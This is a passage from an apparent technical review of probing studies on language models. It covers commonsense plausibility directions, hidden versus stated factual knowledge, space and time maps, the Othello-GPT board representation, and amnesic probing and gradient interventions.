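Correct answers can also mislead, because BERT may simply have learned which words occur together, as Petroni and colleagues acknowledge. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tests for this by negating LAMA's statements or putting a misleading word in front of them, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". This leads to errors like the one in the paper's subtitle, "Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly". Although LAMA's scores are a lower bound on the answers a model can produce, they may overstate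 what it understands.

### Probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for common sense in the representations instead, using sentences that experts had sorted into four categories. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. An impossible event breaks a law of nature, while an inconceivable one makes no sense in any possible world. Earlier studies had cast doubt on whether language models can make such distinctions, but they relied largely on the probability a model assigns to a sentence, which depends on much besides plausibility.

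The sentences used to fit the probes came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), by Hu, Sosa and Ullman. They form matched sets. For example, "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) has a counterpart that ends in "inside a sigh" (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction from the representations of the final full stop. The direction classifies a new pair of sentences correctly if it scores them in the right order. This is easier than labelling sentences one at a time because it needs no threshold. Lepori and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation on the sentences used for fitting, without using the test data.

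They then tested the directions on three other datasets with different kinds of violation. In the dataset used for fitting, impossible events break physical laws and inconceivable ones put an abstract thing where a concrete one belongs. One test dataset has biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. In the other two, the inconceivable sentences describe lifeless things doing what only people can do, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". Success on these datasets would suggest that a direction captures something more general than the violations it was fitted on.

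Lepori and colleagues compared the new directions with sentence probability, random directions, and the first three principal components, the directions along which representations of ordinary text vary most. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the new directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories in the test data, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat the random directions and the principal components.

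The six smaller models gave mixed results. Their directions were less accurate throughout, and sentence probability was better than the directions at telling probable from inconceivable events. Lepori and colleagues infer that no single direction in these models reliably covers both abstract things in the wrong place and lifeless things acting like people. The threshold of 2 billion parameters is only approximate. Four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, so their age and training data may explain part of the difference.

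### Does the direction only track word association?

Word association alone can't explain how a direction sorts all of these sentences. It could sort many of them, since "ice" and "drink" often occur together and "yesterday" and "chill" rarely do, but the test data also includes two kinds of sentence pair that it would not sort correctly. In one, both sentences contain the same words in a different order, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In the other, the less plausible sentence has the more closely associated words. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is inconceivable, although research is more closely associated with microscopes than with the traveler who funds it in the improbable version.

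The directions reliably handled both the reordered sentences and cases like the microscope. Sentence probability did well on the reordered sentences but was systematically wrong about cases like the microscope, which were the only ones where principal components did well.

These pairs test only whether the thing that acts is alive, and none involves an impossible event. None of the three test datasets contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the paper doesn't test how well the direction separating those two categories classifies new sentences. This matters because position along that direction correlates with people's ratings of how easy a sentence is to picture, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to tell the impossible from the inconceivable. But the inconceivable sentences used to fit the direction contain words like "sigh", which are hard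 to picture in any sentence, so the direction may partly track abstract nouns.

### The order in which the distinctions appear

Lepori and colleagues also compared the directions across training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, across layers, and across model sizes. In all three comparisons, the directions first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also struggle with this last distinction. In *Shades of Zero*, the probabilities that models give to sentences had shown the same order over training, but model size had little effect.

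The coarse distinctions may come first because they require less knowledge of the world. Word patterns alone are enough to identify many inconceivable sentences, but knowing that snow can chill a drink and fire can't requires some physics. This fits with results on the Winograd task, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns. Scores on it rise late, after much more pretraining text than models need to learn grammar. However, the evidence on training comes from one model and from the dataset used to fit the directions.

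### Agreement with people, and a steering check

People don't always agree about what is possible. To see whether the representations reflect this, Lepori and colleagues recorded each sentence's position along three of the directions and trained a logistic regression to predict how many people would put the sentence in each category. They tested the regression on sentences left out of training. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, with the share of people who called each event possible and two predictions of that share.

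| "Someone is about to…" | People | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly change from row to row, while those from the directions follow people's answers, including their uncertainty about staying awake for five days. The directions also did better than the baselines over the full datasets. They give three numbers per sentence and probability gives only one, but that can't fully explain their better results, because three principal components or three random directions did worse.

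A direction that predicts people's judgments might not affect what the model writes. In a preliminary check, Lepori and colleagues added multiples of the directions to the representations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Gemma normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". It produced "song" and "video game" when pushed towards the impossible, and "smile" when pushed towards the inconceivable. But the method often failed. For example, Llama still had someone hit a ball with a "bat" or "club" when pushed towards the inconceivable.

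They also measured how improbable each continuation was under the unaltered model. As expected, improbability was lowest with no push and rose through the improbable, impossible and inconceivable directions. But almost any disturbance makes a model's text less probable, and they did not test random directions for comparison. The order could also arise if the directions differ in length, since a longer one disturbs the model more. The examples are therefore better evidence than the measurements that the directions affect meaning.

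### Facts and context, layer by layer

*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined where in a model factual information becomes available to a probe, using linear probes trained on the layers of nine models with nine datasets. One dataset contains true and false statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, probe accuracy on these statements was 48.1 per cent at the first layer, 98.5 per cent a quarter of the way up and 99.3 per cent at the halfway point. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, accuracy peaked at 76.3 per cent around the middle and fell to 69.3 per cent at the last layer.

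Jin and colleagues conclude that models process simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. This is partly circular, because they call a dataset easy if probes do well on it at an early or middle layer. The conclusion also rests partly on misleading accuracy figures for CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements such as "A chicken has two right wings". Probe accuracy barely changed between the first layer and the middle, from 74.1 to 75.8 per cent, which they take to mean that the model can already do the task at an early layer. But the F1 score rose from 0.034 to 0.515 and AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75. At the first layer, the probe was giving nearly every statement the more common label. When asked directly, three chat models also did worse on CommonClaim than on all but one of the other datasets, so it is not an easy dataset.

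Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied facts that a model reads in its prompt in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* They invented four passwords for "the president's laptop", had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting each, and gave Llama 2 models one passage followed by a question about the password. They used a linear probe on the question's tokens to identify which password the passage contained, and measured how many bits of uncertainty the probe removed, out of a maximum of 2 for four equally likely passwords. The information appeared first at relevant words such as "password" and spread to other tokens in higher layers.

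Adding irrelevant passages before the question disrupted the middle layers of the 70-billion-parameter model. With five such passages, the information measured at the question's last token fell from 1.08 to −0.44 bits in layers 35 to 39. A negative figure means that the probe did worse than it would have by ignoring the representation. In layers 45 to 49, the information fell only from 1.83 to 1.65 bits, and the model still answered nearly every question correctly.

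Ju and colleagues describe the loss in the middle layers as forgetting, but the probe read only one token. The vectors for the passage probably still contained the password, and later layers could use it.

### Represented and stated knowledge

If a probe can extract facts that a model fails to state, prompting will underestimate what the model knows. Measuring the difference requires the same test inside and outside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as

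K = correct answers scored above wrong ones / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

A question with two correct answers and three wrong ones has six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and a method that scores the correct answer higher in five of them gets K = 0.83. The external score can use only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for the word "True" when the model judges the answer. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's joint representation of the question and answer.

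On roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, the probe measured on average 40 per cent more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for a Gemma model and 14 per cent for a Llama model. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had added that answer to the list of candidate answers themselves, so the result shows that the answer could be recognised from the representation, but not that the model could recall it.

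Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most such hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe.

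The model's threshold for answering "yes" was in the wrong place. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 9 and 8 points for two valid conclusions and by 6 and 5 for two invalid ones. The model says yes to all four, but requiring a lead of 7 would make every answer correct. One such adjustment, fitted on arguments with other logical structures, raised the real model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Showing it four worked examples did about as well. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

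A misplaced threshold doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on how answers rank. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did on new kinds of data. Gekhman and colleagues' probe, trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, may have picked up similar clues, so part of the 40 per cent may not be knowledge stored in the model.

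In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for facts known to be in the training data. They used OLMo 2, whose training text is public, and wrote four-choice questions about things that appear in it exactly once. Their headline comparison for the 7-billion-parameter model is between a probe's average confidence in the correct answers, which was 84 per cent, and a figure of 54 per cent for the model's own answers. A probe that was just as confident in wrong answers would also get 84 per cent. A second classifier allows a fairer comparison, because it scores all four options and picks the highest.

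| OLMo 2 model | Model's own answers, per cent correct | Classifier's choices, per cent correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 53.64 | 75.70 | 22.06 |
| 13 billion | 60.92 | 77.45 | 16.53 |
| 32 billion | 68.23 | 79.36 | 11.13 |

The gap halves as the models grow. These figures probably overstate the gap, because ten of the eleven answers that count towards each model's score were sampled with some randomness, while the classifier always takes its best option. Giving the smallest model five examples raised its accuracy to 63.28 per cent and closed over two-fifths of its gap.

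The classifier also got 52.93 per cent right on questions about events after the smallest model's training data ended, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Ye and colleagues had already removed the questions that any of the three models could answer. Stored knowledge of the events can't explain this score, so the classifier must have used other clues, perhaps in how the options were written. These clues may also explain some of its success on the older facts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes with models' own statements about what a user's request requires. To check for such clues, it tests the probes on deliberately misleading requests, alongside classifiers given only the words or a general-purpose sentence embedding.

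## Space, time and the state of a described world

A city's latitude and longitude are numbers, so a probe that predicts them is a regression instead of a classifier, and a researcher can plot its predictions on a map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with Llama 2 models and got a rough map of the world. They took the map as evidence that language models learn more than "superficial statistics" about words. Whether the map shows this depends on how much of it comes from the model rather than the probe.

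### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark collected three sets of place names, covering the world, the United States and New York City. They also collected three sets of items with dates: historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. They gave a frozen model each name or headline, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", and saved the vector for the last token of that text.

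The probe is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with an L2 penalty:

Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

Each row of A is the vector for one name, and the matching row of Y holds its latitude and longitude, or its date. The right-hand side gives the best coefficients directly, so the probe needs no step-by-step training. The score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

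A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than the average gets a negative score.

The table shows R² on names left out of training, for probes 60 per cent of the way through the model's layers. The nonlinear probe is a small network with 256 hidden units.

| Dataset | Names | 7B model, linear | 7B model, nonlinear | 70B model, linear | 70B model, nonlinear |
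|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe never raised R² by more than 0.02 and often lowered it, so a weighted sum is enough to extract the information these probes can recover. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It also rose with model size, and was much higher for Llama 2 than for Pythia, an older family trained on about a seventh as much text. R² was lowest for places in New York, probably because most of the schools, bridges and housing blocks there are obscure.

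Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to compute a place's rough location when it processes the name, even if the prompt doesn't ask for it. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a nonlinear probe on models tuned for geography and reports a different pattern, with location most precise in the later layers. But its prompts asked for the coordinates of a described place, so the last layers were preparing to output them.

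### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the main objection. Suppose a model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A latitude probe can then give the Norway feature a coefficient of 62, the Italy feature 43 and the Kenya feature 1, roughly the latitudes of those countries' centres. It will put Oslo at 62 degrees north, two degrees off. The resulting map will look convincing, but the probe will have learned the countries' positions from its training labels, and the model will have supplied only the country each place is in.

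Such a probe could not place Italy if its training data contained no Italian places. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore retrained their probes with one country, state, borough, century, decade or year missing, and tested them on the missing block. They measured proximity error, the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to the true position than the prediction for the name itself. Random predictions would score 0.5. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

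| Dataset | Missing block | Error with the block in training | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For countries, the error more than doubles, which means that much of the probe's accuracy on Italian places depends on having seen other Italian places. But 0.164 is still far better than random, and unrelated country features could not explain that. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography, because broader features could produce the same result. A feature for southern Europe, for example,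 would put Italy near Greece and Spain. The small losses for dates are also weak evidence, since the probe can usually interpolate from centuries on both sides of the missing one.

They also found single neurons whose activity tracked location or date. When they fixed one "time neuron" at different values, the 7-billion-parameter model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book was written. This is evidence that the neuron affects the output, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a map. In five of the ten passages where switching off one "space neuron" harmed the model's predictions most, the next word was "Europe", a pattern that a neuron for a region would also produce.

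Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well a place's country alone predicts its coordinates. On Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, assigning each place the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 on both. A high R² on this dataset therefore cannot show whether a model represents the spatial layout of places or only which country each one is in.

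Accuracy within countries is more informative. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true positions, then correlated what remained. The correlation for the Llama probe was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, so the probe ordered places within a country only roughly. When a whole continent was left out of the probe's training data, every representation tested did worse than predicting the average position of the missing places. A probe that had found a general direction for latitude should have done better. The model may still have such a direction, because the probe could have fit its training data using regional features instead.

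One of Barenholtz's results shows that Llama 2 represents more about positions within countries than the ordinary world-map probe extracts. He removed from the model's representations everything that could be predicted linearly from a place's country, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53, higher than the ordinary probe's. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.864 on US places also suggests a map finer than countries, although their probe could be using a place's state there as it uses a place's country on the world map.

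### How word statistics can produce a map

Barenholtz also trained the same probes on static word vectors, which do not change with context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of roughly 0.5 for coordinates. Vectors learned separately for each Wikipedia article, which can distinguish places that share a name, gave 0.79. Llama was clearly more precise, with a median error of 758 kilometres for the same places, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors. But much of the geographic information was already available from the words that tend to occur near a place's name, as Gupta and colleagues' 2015 study of cities and countries had suggested.

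Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how this can happen. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j their overall frequencies. Karkada and colleagues assume that

P_ij = P_i P_j C(distance between i and j)

so that, for example, how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Word embeddings capture the strongest patterns in these co-occurrences, and the paper proves that under this assumption the patterns are waves. For month number m, the two slowest waves are proportional to

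cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

which arrange the months in a circle. Years do not wrap around, so they form a curve with open ends, made of waves of increasing frequency. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate the year, and it becomes more precise as it uses more of them. Measurements on word embeddings and large language models match these predictions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves of this kind directly to Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates and US places, using Llama-2-7B.

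The months still form a circle even when Karkada and colleagues delete every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. Word statistics and a map are therefore compatible, although Gurnee and Tegmark's framing suggests they are alternatives. Statistics about which words occur together can give a model smoothly ordered representations of dates and places, so a probe that reads these representations does not show that the model has learned geography in any other way.

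### The Othello board

A board game allows a stricter test, because the researcher knows the exact state of the world after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour. The disc on a square can therefore change colour many times, and a list of moves does not directly show the current board.

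Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E6", and the model received no rules and no picture of the board. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate on test games was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

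Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

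Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reached the opposite conclusion by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly at three of the model's eight layers.

| Probe and labels | First layer | Fourth layer | Eighth layer |
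|---|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if m and t are equal, and white if they differ. Suppose a linear probe computes am + bt + k and classifies a disc as black when the result is positive and white when it is negative. For black discs, the result must be positive when (m, t) is (1, 1) and when it is (−1, −1). Adding those two results gives 2k, so k must be positive. For white discs, the result must be negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Those results also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, even though m and t are each perfectly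 readable.

A nonlinear probe can combine m and t, so it can convert the model's encoding into black and white. The large gap between Li and colleagues' two probes therefore arose mostly because only the nonlinear one could make this conversion. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirms the result with a separately trained model, and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a model with one layer.

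### Changing the board inside the model

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its board, Li and colleagues altered it during a game. They picked a square, say a white disc on E6, and changed the representation of the latest move until the probe reported a black disc there. Each small change had the form

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the representation, L is the cross-entropy between the probe's answer and the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. The next layer partly undid the change, because it also drew on the unaltered representations of earlier moves. They therefore repeated the procedure at each later layer.

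They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most probable moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such positions never appeared in training, so the model could not have memorised the legal moves for them.

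Nanda and colleagues got similar results with less effort. They added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to each layer's representation, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02. The directions they found by probing therefore affect the moves the model predicts.

From about move 30 of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer of OthelloGPT than the complete board. Changing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the model may combine the board with simpler rules that work when few squares are empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research as showing that the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves, but that account is too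 simple for the second half of a game.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Models pretrained on ordinary language often did worse than those that were not.

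Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that did not depend on a trained probe, so they found a linear map from one model's representations to another's and measured how similar the two sets became. The similarities ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. Because this measurement compares the models with each other and not with the board, it is weaker evidence of an internal board than the earlier probes provided, although Yuan and Søgaard describe it as stronger. Models trained on the same games could have similar representations because they read the same moves and predict similar next moves. The highest similarity, 97.2 per cent, was between two models trained on only 20,000 random games, and about a third of the moves they predicted were illegal. The interventions remain the best evidence that a model can learn and use a board, although they concern small models trained only on Othello.

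### Spatial relations in ordinary sentences

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using ordinary English sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is unsurprising, because the sentence contains the word "above" and the probe may only have detected that word.

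If a model represents three-dimensional space, its directions for "above" and "below" should be opposites. Tehenan and colleagues scored how well each pair of relations fitted this pattern, with 1 as a perfect fit. At layer 24, "left" and "right" scored 0.96, but "in front" and "behind" scored only 0.11. After they reduced the representations to a few principal components, every pair scored at least 0.97. The pattern therefore occupies a small part of the representation, and the reduction itself may account for some of the close fit.

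A probe can also fail to predict a spatial relation between places whose locations it can extract. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), a linear probe could extract the coordinates of places but predicted the distance between two places with an R² of only 0.20. A low score is expected even if both locations are perfectly readable, because calculating distance involves squaring the differences between coordinates, which a weighted sum cannot do.

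### Representing space and reasoning about it

A model represents space if a probe can extract a location from it. To reason about space, it must also combine such information to work out something new, such as which way a person faces after turning left. *PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) used prompts to test reasoning. In one question, a person drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen from a balcony, and the model must pick the one most likely to break.

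PROST ("Physical Reasoning about Objects through Space and Time") found that language models lacked this kind of reasoning, although Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz cite it as evidence that they have it, perhaps because of its name. The best model without extra training on question answering got 31.8 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. UnifiedQA, which had such training, got 46.7 per cent on a slightly smaller set of questions.

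The models were also inconsistent. Their average accuracy was 40.0 per cent when the correct object came last in the description and 9.0 per cent when it came third. Swapping "most" for "least" changed the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 by an average of 30.6 points. Larger models did only slightly better, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues concluded that more text alone was unlikely to help much.

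Only 16 of PROST's 18,736 questions are about directions. The rest are about the mass, height and circumference of objects, and whether they stack, roll, break and so on. PROST therefore mainly tests everyday physics, and its results are for models from 2018 to 2020.

Later models did better on some physical questions. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning?*, report that GPT-4 handled practical scenarios well, such as choosing an object to cushion a fragile gift. But when asked directly about properties such as stiffness and brittleness, it agreed with the reference answers only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for people. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result doesn't show the limits of current models.

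Precise geography was still difficult for strong models in 2025. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well models connect coordinates with places. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right country in 96.8 per cent of cases but the right city in only 23.0 per cent, and no model reached 25 per cent for cities. Barenholtz's probes are also much better at placing a name in the right country than at locating it within that country. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

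*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) examines the representations in language models, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, as they solve spatial problems. Linear probes for the relevant spatial quantities reached an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40, far below the scores for naming a place on the world map. Copying middle-layer representations from one problem into another reliably shifted the model's answer towards the first problem's solution, so these representations did affect the reasoning. But they were short-lived, and different kinds of problems shared few features. The model seems to form representations for each task instead of using one general map.

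## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so the probe's score shows that a property can be extracted, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes this as a main limitation of probing. The model uses a property if changing it in the representation changes what the model does. Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board changed its moves, which is evidence of use. Most of the results on syntax trees and coordinates show only that these properties can be extracted.

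### Properties the model did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then checked whether a probe could still find that property. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. From a large dataset of such pairs, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They built two similar sets, one in which every subject was singular and one in which every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

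They then froze the networks and trained a small neural probe on other sentences, half of them in each class. These are its accuracies for a network that averages its hidden states over the sentence:

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs, per cent | Trained with the property held constant, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

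Across four kinds of network, holding a property constant in training lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. Starting a network from random word vectors instead, and training it on the full dataset, lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But even with random vectors, probes did better than guessing, and their accuracy was about the same whether or not the property had varied in training.

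The sets were not perfectly uniform, because the automatic rules for sorting sentences agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 88 to 89 per cent of the time. A synthetic test in the same paper avoids this problem. A network had to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings, regardless of the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" far more often than chance. It did worse on smaller networks, although networks with 10 units solved the main task as well as those with 600. Spare capacity apparently lets a network keep information that the task doesn't require.

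### Correcting a representation with the probe's gradient

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the representation and see what happens to the output. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this with subject-verb agreement in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a state forward. They measured how often the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one when other words separated the verb from its subject. Probes showed that in sentences the model got wrong, information about the subject's number was often faulty from the start, before any misleading noun appeared.

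They therefore paused the model right after the subject and edited its state with the same kind of gradient step that Li and colleagues later used on Othello-GPT. With a step size of 0.5, the edit moved the probe's prediction of whether the verb would be singular or plural slightly towards the correct answer. The model then processed the rest of the sentence from the new state.

Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on grammatical sentences with randomly substituted words. Before the correction, the model scored "suggest" slightly above "suggests" in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", at −5.70 against −5.75. After it, the score for "suggest" fell to −6.44, while the score for "suggests" and the model's predictions for the other words barely changed.

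This is good evidence that the direction found by the probe affects the model's choice of verb. The method cannot improve the model in practice, because computing the gradient requires the correct answer. Giulianelli and colleagues do not report a comparison with random changes of the same size, though random changes would be unlikely to favour the correct verb so consistently.

### Removing a property

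Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the opposite approach and deleted the property. If a linear probe has the coefficients w, one can remove its direction from a representation h by computing

h′ = h − w (w · h) / (w · w)

The result satisfies w · h′ = 0, so the probe gives every text the same score. In the earlier toy example, the past-tense sentences had the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2), the present-tense ones had (0, 1) and (1, 2), and w was (2, 0). For the first sentence, w · h = 6 and w · w = 4, so h′ = (3, 1) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1). The same calculation turns the other three vectors into (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Both tenses now have the same two vectors, so no probe can tell the tenses apart.

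In a real model, a new probe can usually still find the property in another direction after the first probe's directions are removed. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its directions, trains another on what is left, and continues until a probe does barely better than guessing the most common label. They applied it to BERT's last layer and passed the edited vectors to the part of the model that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

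In this experiment, BERT could see each word and only had to reproduce it. Its accuracy was 94 per cent before any removal, and the last two columns show its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label), per cent | Directions removed | Words correct after removal, per cent | After random removal, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
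| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions. When BERT had to predict hidden words, accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. It fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent on conjunctions, compared with 42.9 to 34.3 per cent on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

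In BERT's last layer, phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can extract but the model does not use. The probes beat the most common label by about 25 points, yet removing the information they found slightly improved word prediction. When words were hidden from BERT, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did some harm, so BERT may use them there and only retain them in later layers.

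Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation was 0.085, but with six properties, only a very strong correlation could be distinguished from chance. The number of directions removed also varied greatly between properties. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. As a check, the researchers gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 96 or 97 per cent for the last four properties in the table but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

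### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

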